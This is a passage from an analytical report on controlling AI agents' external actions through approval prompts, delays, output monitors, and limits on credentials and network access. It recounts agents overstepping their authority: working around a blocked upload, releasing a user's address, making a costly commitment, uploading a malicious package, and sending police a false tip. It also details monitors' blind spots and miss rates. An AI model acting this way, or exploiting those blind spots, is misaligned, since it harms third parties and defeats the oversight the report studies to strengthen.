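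A bare prompt might show her the customer's name, the subject line "Overdue invoice" and two buttons. She would almost certainly press "allow". A fuller prompt would show the whole message, which is the draft she used to get from the assistant.

A request for approval can look harmless even when the reviewer sees all of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows where the file came from can see the problem.

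They showed 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them forbidden, in one of four formats. People approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43.3% when they saw its exact details, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The rate was 24.2% with a format that also joined the relevant steps into one statement, though that last drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. A typical decision took 33 seconds with this last format and 16 with the short description. At 33 seconds each, the manager would need about 17 minutes for her thirty-one emails.

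An approval prompt may give a user less control than a draft. With a draft of a reminder email, she can delete one line and send the rest. Many prompts offer only a yes or a no, so she would have to refuse the whole email or type a new instruction and wait for another version. If the text changes after she approves it, the program has to ask again, or her approval will cover an email she never saw.

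When someone refuses an action, the program passes the refusal back to the model, which may try something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that tools let people distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. If the manager means "don't tell customers about former staff" but says only "don't send this email", the agent might send the same line by text message.

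At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. Each refusal from that check now comes with an instruction not to work around it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision to a person. If there is no screen to show the question on, it ends the session instead.

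The last possibility is that nobody answers the approval prompt. If the agent asks to send an email at two in the morning, the email stays unsent until someone approves it. As before the company had an agent, nothing goes out until a person acts, but the company loses the overnight work it wanted the agent for.

### One action, a plan, a category or everything at once

If the manager approves each action, she has the most chances to catch a mistake but also the most to read. She could instead approve a plan, such as "find overdue invoices, check each customer's history, send reminders". People seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions.

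A developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because she has changed her mind about what she wants, so the thirteenfold difference does not show thirteen times the vigilance. A plan is also written before the agent has found anything out. The roofing company's plan would have looked sensible because the agent had not yet opened the staff file. Checkpoints during the work might help with this, and Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred them to a single confirmation at the end.

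Approval by category lets a person decide in advance about a type of action, for example by always allowing calendar changes and never allowing deletions. A category can cover more than the person expects. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, discovered this in late September 2026 after asking Muse to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that the agent agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, the agent sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out and knew nothing about it.

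But Robb had given Muse standing permission to reply to Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), though he expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Muse sent the address in a Marketplace reply, so it arguably acted within its permission, which covered replies in that channel regardless of what they disclosed.

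*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested permission categories based on consequences with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

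The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the prompt appeared. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, against 40.3% in the group that decided on every action one by one. Part of the gap could arise because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked, but that can't explain all of it. Of the 35 people with rules, 31 saw the prompt for $12 of travel insurance and 19 said yes. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% in the other group. Perhaps people felt they had already been careful when they set the rules.

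The broadest form of human approval is given once, at setup. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that a single prompt at setup does little once an agent has been acting for some time. One example is a coding agent whose operator had let it find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog. In February 2026, a software maintainer rejected the agent's contribution and then reported that the agent had published a personal attack on him. The operator reportedly had not read the post before it was published.

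### The Davos sponsorship

In another of Yao's cases, taken from a March 2026 New York Times report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there, and went to bed. Overnight, the agent contacted people involved in the forum and negotiated with one of them, a Swiss businessman. By the time Heyneman woke up, it had committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000.

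Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend, roughly 15% of the original sum. He got out of most of the commitment, but only through an awkward negotiation and by paying an amount he had not agreed to beforehand.

A prompt at setup would not have helped. It would have asked whether the agent could send messages on his behalf, and he wanted it to. A plan would probably have read "contact organisers, propose a talk, request meetings", and he would have approved that too.

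Whether a rule to ask before spending money would have helped depends on what the software counts as spending. The agent made the commitment in words during a negotiation, and no money moved that night. A prompt attached to the payment system would have appeared only when the bill came, after the organisers already had a promise to hold him to.

If the agent had needed approval for every message, he would have found the agreement among the others in the morning and would probably have noticed the figure of 24,000 francs. It would be better for the agent to ask only before agreeing to a payment above, say, 200 francs, whatever the channel, and to show him the sum. That would have interrupted him once. The agent would have had to wait until he woke up, and he might have lost the offer, but in this case losing it would not have hurt him.

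That prompt appears only if something detects a promise to pay in the middle of a friendly email, which a spending limit on a bank card can't do.

### How people answer prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. The company had earlier reported 93%. These high rates are not proof that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 99.9% of commands.

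Anthropic's controlled test is more informative. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it stood to benefit from a low rate. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful.

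The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have pressed "allow" many times stop reading the prompts. The low starting point must have another cause. It may be automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own checking, which can affect even the first prompt of the day. Another possible cause is that shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) are hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

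That paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched to automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for users to judge the action.

Experienced users switch approval prompts off more often. Notes on jc-aiwiki summarise an earlier Anthropic study in which automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with 750 or more sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the rate of users interrupting the agent while it worked also rose, from 5% to about 9%. So many experienced users were still supervising the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving actions beforehand.

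That may be a sensible way to supervise coding, where the developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but it is much less useful for email. The roofing company's message left within a fraction of a second of the agent's request, so the manager would have had no chance to stop it.

Human review can also fail when the reviewer has only one document to check and a professional duty to check it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. The passenger's lawyers kept defending the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

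In principle, this was a very good publication step, because nothing could reach the court without a lawyer's signature, the lawyer risked a penalty, and looking up a case takes a few minutes. The court described lawyers as having a gatekeeping role, which Yao notes the lawyers in this case abandoned. Kraakman's third condition requires gatekeepers who can and will prevent the misconduct, and the signing lawyer could have prevented it but did not. The researcher tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real.

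### Holding an action back

A delay needs less of a person's attention than an approval prompt. The program queues the agent's email and sends it after a set time unless someone cancels it. Gmail's "Undo Send" works this way, holding a message for up to thirty seconds so the sender can cancel it, rather than retrieving it after it has been sent.

A thirty-second delay helps a person who notices a mistake just after pressing send, but it doesn't help when an agent works at night. The roofing company would need to hold its emails until perhaps an hour after the manager arrives, which would give her nearly two minutes to check each of the thirty-one. But if she is off sick, the emails still go out on schedule with the false line. A queue that sends nothing without her approval is safer, and it amounts to an approval prompt that she can answer at a convenient time.

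Batching has its own drawback: a reviewer can easily miss the line about theft when it appears in only one of thirty-one similar payment reminders. Some tasks also can't wait for the next batch. Someone buying a second-hand keyboard will find another seller if a reply takes eight hours, although a reminder about an invoice that is six weeks late can wait that long.

A company can hold its agent's payments in several ways. It can let the agent fill a basket but not check out, or prepare bank transfers that a person releases each afternoon. Card payments often have a built-in delay. A hotel, for example, can reserve money on a guest's card and collect it days later, but the hotel controls that delay, so the guest can't count on using it to cancel. Holding the money also doesn't cancel a promise already made, as the Davos case shows. A hold works best when the seller hears nothing until a person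 has released the order.

### What can be taken back

Once an external action has happened, undoing it usually depends on somebody else.

| External action | What the deployer can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Send a correction; recall works at best inside one organisation's mail system | The recipient has read it and may have forwarded it |
| Public post | Delete or edit it | Copies, screenshots and readers who never see the correction |
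| Form submission | Ask to amend or withdraw it, if the receiver allows that | A record with the receiver, a missed deadline or a decision already made |
| Payment | Seek a refund or dispute a card charge; a bank transfer usually needs the recipient's cooperation | Fees, lost time, and the whole sum if the recipient refuses |

Money that an agent spends by mistake is often easier to recover than information it discloses, because a £40 refund leaves the buyer where they started. Some payment services sell or include cover for losses that aren't refunded. PPC Land describes a protection scheme linked to Muse purchases with a refund guarantee of up to £1,000 and free returns up to £250, though it doubts that terms written in pounds fitted a product then available only in the United States.

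Robb can't get his address back from the buyer. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. The former roofer is in a worse position than Robb, because a correction would have to repeat the accusation to deny it.

Muse's approval prompts don't match how reversible its actions are. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta promised a separate approval for every purchase when it launched the agent in Britain, even where the user has connected the shop and saved a card. Yet one standing setting had been enough to release a home address. The choice is understandable because users probably worry most about their money, but returning a wrongly bought keyboard is easier than undoing the release of an address.

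Where undo is reliable, it can replace approval. Anthropic's automated mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because developers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. None of the four actions in the table has a comparable way to undo it.

### Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law under which electronic agents can form contracts that nobody reviewed, also lets individuals undo some mistakes. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must notify the other party promptly on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have used or benefited from it.

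Suppose the roofing company operates in a state with this law and uses an agent to sell spare tiles. A homeowner who wants 60 tiles types 600, and the agent takes the order without repeating the number. If she reports the mistake as soon as she notices it and sends the tiles back unused, she doesn't have to pay. If the agent had asked "600 tiles, is that right?" and she had confirmed, section 10 would not release her from the order. The company can't remove this right in its terms of sale, so it has a good reason to have the agent confirm quantities.

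The rule protects people who deal with a deployer's agent but does very little for the deployer. If the deployer's agent orders 400 pallets of slate instead of 40, no individual has made the error, so the Act leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake. Heyneman would have had the same difficulty even if American law had governed the sponsorship, because his agent made the error while dealing with a human being.

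Companies can use another part of section 10. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid an erroneous order if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. The roofing company could agree with its slate supplier that the supplier will telephone about any order above 100 pallets. If the supplier skips the call and the roofing company has followed its part of the procedure, the company can avoid an erroneous order that the call would have caught. In effect, the agreement moves the publication step to the supplier's office, where someone is awake to handle it.

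### The case for asking less often

Defenders of approval prompts can accept most of this evidence and blame the number of prompts. They might argue that developers waste people's limited attention by asking about trivial things. If the agent asked only before actions that are high-stakes and hard to reverse, prompts would be rare enough that people would read them. Yao proposes something similar, with confirmation required before any act that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.

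In Anthropic's test, testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, three times as many as they did after fifty prompts. This supports the first half of the argument, but cutting the number of prompts can't be the whole remedy, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

Yan's experiment comes closer to a direct test, because a third group had a model to filter their prompts. The model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the person for approval. Seven of those ten overreached, and the model had let no overreaching action through. People in this group spent about twelve seconds on each prompt, compared with eight for people who had to review every action, though harder requests may take longer. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the 40.3% in the group with no filter.

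An eleven-minute session leaves little time for fatigue, so the main benefit of asking less often could hardly show up. Some of the overreach was also welcome. Nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. The results on irreversibility are more troubling for the argument. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action, 12 allowed the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, 12 allowed the $12 insurance, and only 7 allowed a public post saying the user was travelling.

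What an approval prompt shows seems to matter at least as much as how often it appears. Hossain and colleagues more than halved unsafe approvals by changing the prompt's format while keeping the number of requests at twelve. Half of those requests were forbidden, which must have kept people more alert than they would be at work, but this was true for all four groups.

Yao's list would cover all thirty-one of the emails the roofing company's agent sent, because each one affected a third party and couldn't be recalled. To get down to "a few well-placed prompts," the company needs a narrower trigger. A fairly simple one is to ask only when the agent has opened a staff file while preparing the email. That might have produced a single prompt that night, about a fact the manager happened to know, and I expect she would have caught it. But a company that understood the risk in its staff files well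 enough to write that rule would more likely have kept the agent out of them.

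## Output monitoring before an action takes effect

An output monitor is a program, often a second language model, that judges what an agent has done or proposes to do. A blocking monitor must clear an action before it takes effect, so a deployer can have one review each action the agent requests, as the office manager used to do. Unlike her, it can work at two in the morning, and it could check all thirty-one of the roofing company's emails before she had finished reading the first. But it has much less information than she does, and even a small error rate causes trouble when agents act very often.

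### From request to release

Suppose the roofing company puts a blocking monitor on its agent's outgoing mail. The agent submits a request to send an email, specifying the recipient, subject line and body. Before logging in to the mail server, the program that runs the agent passes the request to the monitor, along with context such as the instruction to chase overdue invoices and a list of the agent's earlier steps. The monitor returns a score from 0 to 1, say 0.7, where higher means more suspicious.

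The program then compares the score with a threshold that the company or its supplier has set. The email goes out if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise, the program can refuse the request and tell the agent why, or hold the email until a person has looked at it. A company could also set two thresholds, so that the program refuses the worst requests and sends the manager only the doubtful ones.

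Anthropic has published the design of one such monitor, the automated check that replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code. Many actions skip the check, including reading files and editing files inside the project. For the rest, a model first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it gets the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions clear the first pass, which limits the cost of the slower second one.

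The model applies more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletions and sending internal data to outsiders. It also checks whether the user authorised the action, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The check is meant to stop such deletions, because the job might have belonged to someone else. The roofing company's agent made much the same mistake with two men who shared a surname.

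However, Anthropic's monitor would have had trouble detecting that mistake. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic leaves these out so that a persuasive agent or instructions planted in a document can't sway the decision. As a result, the monitor can't distinguish details the agent found in a record from ones it made up. It would receive the line about theft without the staff file, so it couldn't detect that the file belonged to another man. It might still flag the email, since nobody had asked the agent to accuse anyone. If the agent had instead asked for £4,000 from a customer who owed £400, the email would have looked normal.

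More context doesn't always help a monitor. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the file contents, the monitor did worse on a test set of unauthorised actions, possibly because a longer record includes more of the agent's own framing. Hossain and colleagues found the opposite with people, who approved fewer forbidden requests when they saw more of the history. But Anthropic's monitor missed fewer attacks when it was later given specific facts, such as whether a code repository is public. A monitor may benefit more from a few relevant facts than from the full record.

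### Reviewing the records afterwards

A monitor can also review the records after the agent has acted. The deployer can then use a slower, more thorough model because no action is waiting on the result, and a customer complaint may already have pointed to a problem. If the roofing company found the false line the next morning, it could close the staff files before the agent's next run, but it could not stop the first email. How much harm the review prevents depends on how soon it happens.

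Detection can come long after the action. When Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in July 2026, it had found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). That scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At three minutes per transcript, a person would have needed about 230 working years to review those 9.2 million, so human review was impractical. The result therefore depends on how well the software recognises incidents. Anthropic has asked METR to investigate the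 four incidents independently.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. Someone reading the records the next day could have had the package removed and warned the owners, but only a control that acted before the upload could have protected all fifteen systems.

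### A million actions a day

A blocking monitor's error rates can look excellent and still produce flags that are almost all wrong. The following numbers are hypothetical. A company hosts agents for consumers, and together they take a million external actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, meaning that it flags one harmless action in 200. On an average day, the results would be:

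| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 5,000 | about 994,990 | 999,990 |

So the monitor raises about 5,009 flags, but only 9 of the flagged actions, or about 0.18%, are harmful. If a person takes three minutes to review each flag, the company needs about 250 hours of review a day, or 31 people working eight-hour shifts.

The cause is the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful before any monitor has looked at them. Here it is 10 in a million. The false-alarm rate is small, but it applies to nearly a million harmless actions, while the 90% applies to only ten harmful ones. In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, the chance p that a flagged action is harmful is:

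p = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Few base rates have been published. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's review of past records found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses (100 in a million) and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002% (2 in a million). The hypothetical 10 falls between these two limits. The comparison is rough because many responses don't lead to an external action and the review counts only detected cases.

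A company can improve these odds with the same monitor by checking fewer actions. Suppose only 50,000 of the million actions spend money or contact a stranger, and all ten harmful ones are among them. If the company monitors just those, it gets about 250 false alarms instead of 5,000, about one flag in 29 is right, and review takes 13 hours a day. Claude Code similarly lets an agent read files without a check. The risk is that an exempt action turns out to be harmful.

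With thirty-one emails a night and the same monitor, the roofing company would get about one false alarm a week, which the manager could easily review. But if the company's base rate were also 10 in a million, she would see a correct flag only about once every ten years. By then she would probably be approving flagged emails without reading them.

### When a flag should block

A company can let the program block every flagged action instead of paying people to review flags. Whether this is worthwhile depends on three quantities: p, the chance that a flagged action is harmful; H, the harm it does if it goes ahead; and B, the value lost when the program blocks a harmless action.

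If the program blocks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B. If it releases the action, the expected loss is pH. Blocking is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

p > B / (B + H)

Suppose each harmful action does $10,000 of damage and each wrong block costs $1, perhaps because a reminder goes out a day late. Blocking is then worthwhile if p exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The hypothetical monitor's flags are right 0.18% of the time, which is well above that threshold. Over a day, the company loses about $5,000 to wrong blocks and avoids $90,000 of harm.

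If a wrong block costs $50, perhaps because a customer loses a booking, p has to exceed 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. Blocking would then lose money, since the company would give up $250,000 to avoid the same $90,000. Blocking breaks even when a wrong block costs $18. If 100 actions in a million were harmful instead of 10, it would break even at $180, so a company that doesn't know its base rate can't tell whether blocking saves money.

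Human review is the obvious compromise for the $50 case, but it is worth the cost only if the reviewers recognise enough of the nine harmful actions. At $30 an hour, 250 hours of review cost $7,500 a day, compared with $90,000 of harm. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, paid testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. Reviewers who did no better would prevent about $4,500 of harm a day, less than their wages. Professional reviewers with something at stake would probably do better, though they would also have far more flags to read than the testers did.

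The rule also doesn't show who bears each loss. The deployer usually bears B, because its own task fails, while much of H may fall on strangers such as the former roofer. Suppose a deployer expects to pay only $500 for each $10,000 of harm, because most victims never sue. Blocking then saves it $4,500 a day but loses it $5,000 in wrong blocks, even at $1 each, so it will release actions that it ought to stop. Liability can correct this, but too much would make deployers block harmless actions as well.

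### Error rates of a monitor in use

Of the monitors discussed here, Claude Code's automated check has the most detailed published error rates, though most of them come from Anthropic. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, but with so few cases, the true rate could easily be between about 10% and 30%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

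The first pass alone missed fewer of the 52 unauthorised actions, letting through only 6.6%, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. If both sets of rates held for the hypothetical host, the first pass alone would catch about one more harmful action a day and block about 81,000 more harmless ones. At $10,000 of harm per harmful action, that would be worthwhile only if each wrong block cost less than about 13 cents.

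In Claude Code, wrongly blocking an action does fairly little harm. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task, so the user only waits for one retry. An agent that sends emails or buys tickets often has no other way to do its task.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to some code, the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

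The monitor still does much better than people clicking through prompts. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Its block rate also didn't change with session length. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to a method, so some of that difference may reflect which users chose each one.

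Harder tests give worse results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the monitor at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it facts about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate fell to 7%. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises a much less favourable test, which deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The system stopped 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority.

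| Test of Claude Code's automated check | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions (Anthropic) | | 0.4% |
| 52 real unauthorised actions (Anthropic) | 17% | |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% | |
| 1,053 dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% | |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after strengthening (Anthropic) | 7% | |
| 253 actions with unclear authority (besthub.dev) | 81% | 19.8% |

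Part of the 81% comes from actions that the system allows without sending them to the monitor. Of the 160 actions that reached the monitor, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the others. The test was designed to be difficult, so a typical user would not see these rates. The results suggest that the monitor is much better at detecting a dangerous command than at determining whether the user wanted it run on that particular target.

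Anthropic also ran its monitors on the records of the three break-ins it had studied most closely, and the automated check would have blocked two. The company says its new live blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitoring changes from the month after it disclosed the incidents, so the company already knew what had happened when it developed these monitors. Agents can also evade monitors, and a new one that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

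### The Philadelphia police tip

According to Anthropic, another of its models sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July 2026. Unlike a break-in, the tip would have looked harmless to almost any monitor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on the company's own report and on statements from the police.

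Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. It told the model not to submit anything destructive, and never to log in, open an account, buy anything or enter personal data. But the company later wrote that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask for information about unsolved killings. It described one case and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information about the case. It claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" around the street named on the page at about the time of the killing, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page did not describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted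 the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

Nobody noticed the tip at first. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam. Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test records on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

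No detective appears to have spent any time on the tip, but only because a spam filter happened to block it. Anthropic was as well placed as any deployer to notice the problem, since it had trained the model, written the instructions and kept full records, but it still took ten weeks to find out what its agent had done.

A monitor might have passed the message because the text is polite, contains no threat and accuses no named person. The model hadn't logged in, created an account, entered personal data or bought anything, and a few sentences in a web form would not usually be called "destructive". A monitor that checked whether the user had authorised the action would have found that the user had told the model to choose its own tasks. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, as its task required, and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

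Two further facts made the submission harmful, and neither appears in the text. The form was real, and there was no witness. The same text would have been a good answer to the task on a practice copy of the website, and it could have been a useful lead if a resident who had seen somebody that night had dictated it to an assistant.

Anthropic could have supplied both. It had sent the model to live websites, so the program could have told the monitor that the form was real. No human user was involved, so any claim to remember seeing something had to be false. A monitor that knew this could simply have blocked every first-person eyewitness statement. That rule would be a nuisance in a consumer agent, whose users might ask it to report a pothole they had seen or describe a car accident to an insurer.

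Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms to real websites as one of four types of unintended behaviour, and describes the impact of all the cases as minimal. Besides the tip, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), which cites the New York Times. The department processed none of them.

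Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every case in its report when it tested them. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the company already knew what the tools had to catch. The results also don't show how many harmless forms the tools would block, and nobody can apply the blocking rule to them without that figure. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

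### Harm on the face of an action, and harm that depends on the facts

Kraakman's third and fourth conditions were reliable prevention and detection at reasonable cost. A deployer with a blocking monitor meets them better when the harm is visible in the action itself.

Some actions are obviously harmful, such as an email that threatens the recipient, a post that contains a list of customers' card numbers, or a command to wipe a company's database. These are easy to detect because the monitor needs little information beyond the action itself. The main drawback is false alarms, which a deployer can reduce by monitoring only the riskier types of action. So the fourth condition is largely met.

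The third is met less fully. A monitor that stops about nine in ten dangerous commands is far more reliable than the people in Anthropic's experiment, and the auditors Kraakman discusses also miss frauds. But the monitor works only if every action must pass through it, which depends on how the deployer controls the agent's passwords and network connections. The deployer must also be willing to set a strict threshold. It has good reason to do so when the harm would fall on its own database, but less reason when a stranger would be harmed.

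When an act is harmful only in context, how hard it is to detect depends on where the missing fact is. Some facts are already in the deployer's systems, such as what a customer owes, whether a repository is public or whether a website is live. A program can easily look these up and pass them to the monitor, but someone has to realise in advance that the fact will matter, and Anthropic apparently hadn't thought about tip forms. Other facts are only in somebody's memory, or in records that the deployer has no right to see. To check those, the monitor would have to stop and ask a person, which brings back the approval prompt, so the fourth condition mostly fails for acts that depend on them.

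Monitors are unreliable at judging context-dependent acts, even when the facts are available. In the test with permitted and forbidden targets side by side, the task itself specified which was which, yet the monitor still let most of the unauthorised actions through. A deployer can get round this with a cruder rule, such as holding every form addressed to a public authority. Such a rule works like Kraakman's bouncer. It would have stopped the police tip, but also every honest report that a user wanted to send. Whether that is a good trade depends on B and H. It may well be for tips about murders, but it probably isn't for most of the forms that people fill in.

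The roofing company's email falls between the two types. An accusation of theft in a payment reminder is odd enough that a decent monitor might hold it, whether or not it is true. Suppose instead that the agent had written that the company "had to let him go after an incident with a customer". That would be just as false, but it would look like a natural reply because the customer had complained about him. A monitor would have little reason to flag it, and the roofer could still lose work if the customer repeated it to his new employer.

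## Limits on credentials, tools and network access

If the roofing company had kept its agent out of the staff files, no monitor would have needed to judge a sentence about why the roofer left. Such limits restrict what an agent can do, so a deployer can set them without knowing what the agent will write.

Limits on credentials, tools and network access work at chokepoints, which are places that every action of some kind must pass through. For example, an agent can't open a mailbox without a credential (a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission) or reach a website without a network connection. A deployer owns many of these chokepoints, and ordinary software can enforce a fixed rule at each one, like Kraakman's bouncers. Detection, his fourth condition, is very easy here because the software only compares a request with a list or a number. The main drawback is that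 a fixed rule also refuses many harmless requests, which makes the agent less useful.

### Five kinds of limit

A narrow credential opens only part of a system or permits only some operations. If an agent's token covers only invoices, the accounting system will refuse its requests for staff files, however the agent words them. But somebody has to work out in advance what the job needs, and an agent that needs more has to wait for a new token. This is tedious, which is probably one reason people hand out broad credentials.

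Read-only access lets an agent look up information but not edit or delete it. An agent with read-only access to customer accounts can't delete them, but it also can't correct a wrong phone number. Read-only access also doesn't limit how the agent uses the information it reads. The roofing company's agent, for example, gave a customer the contents of a staff file without ever changing one.

A list of allowed recipients or sites permits messages and connections only to the addresses on it, so a new customer gets no reply until someone adds their address. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) gives some idea of how site restrictions limit an agent, based on two days of small, informal tests of Claude Code. The tool checks each site against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains, and it blocked Reddit, the BBC, The Economist and The Verge before sending any request. Some other sites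 blocked Claude themselves. Most of the time, Claude hadn't read the page Saxton asked about. A list of allowed sites would usually block more than this, because a blocklist covers only the sites someone has thought to add.

Spending and rate limits block actions above a set amount or frequency. A limit of £500 per payment allows a £480 invoice but blocks one for £520. Total spending needs a limit too, because an agent that can't pay £1,500 at once could pay £500 three times. A limit of ten emails an hour would have let the roofing company's agent send only ten of its thirty-one emails in the first hour. These limits also delay the payment of large invoices and slow the agent's work on busy days.

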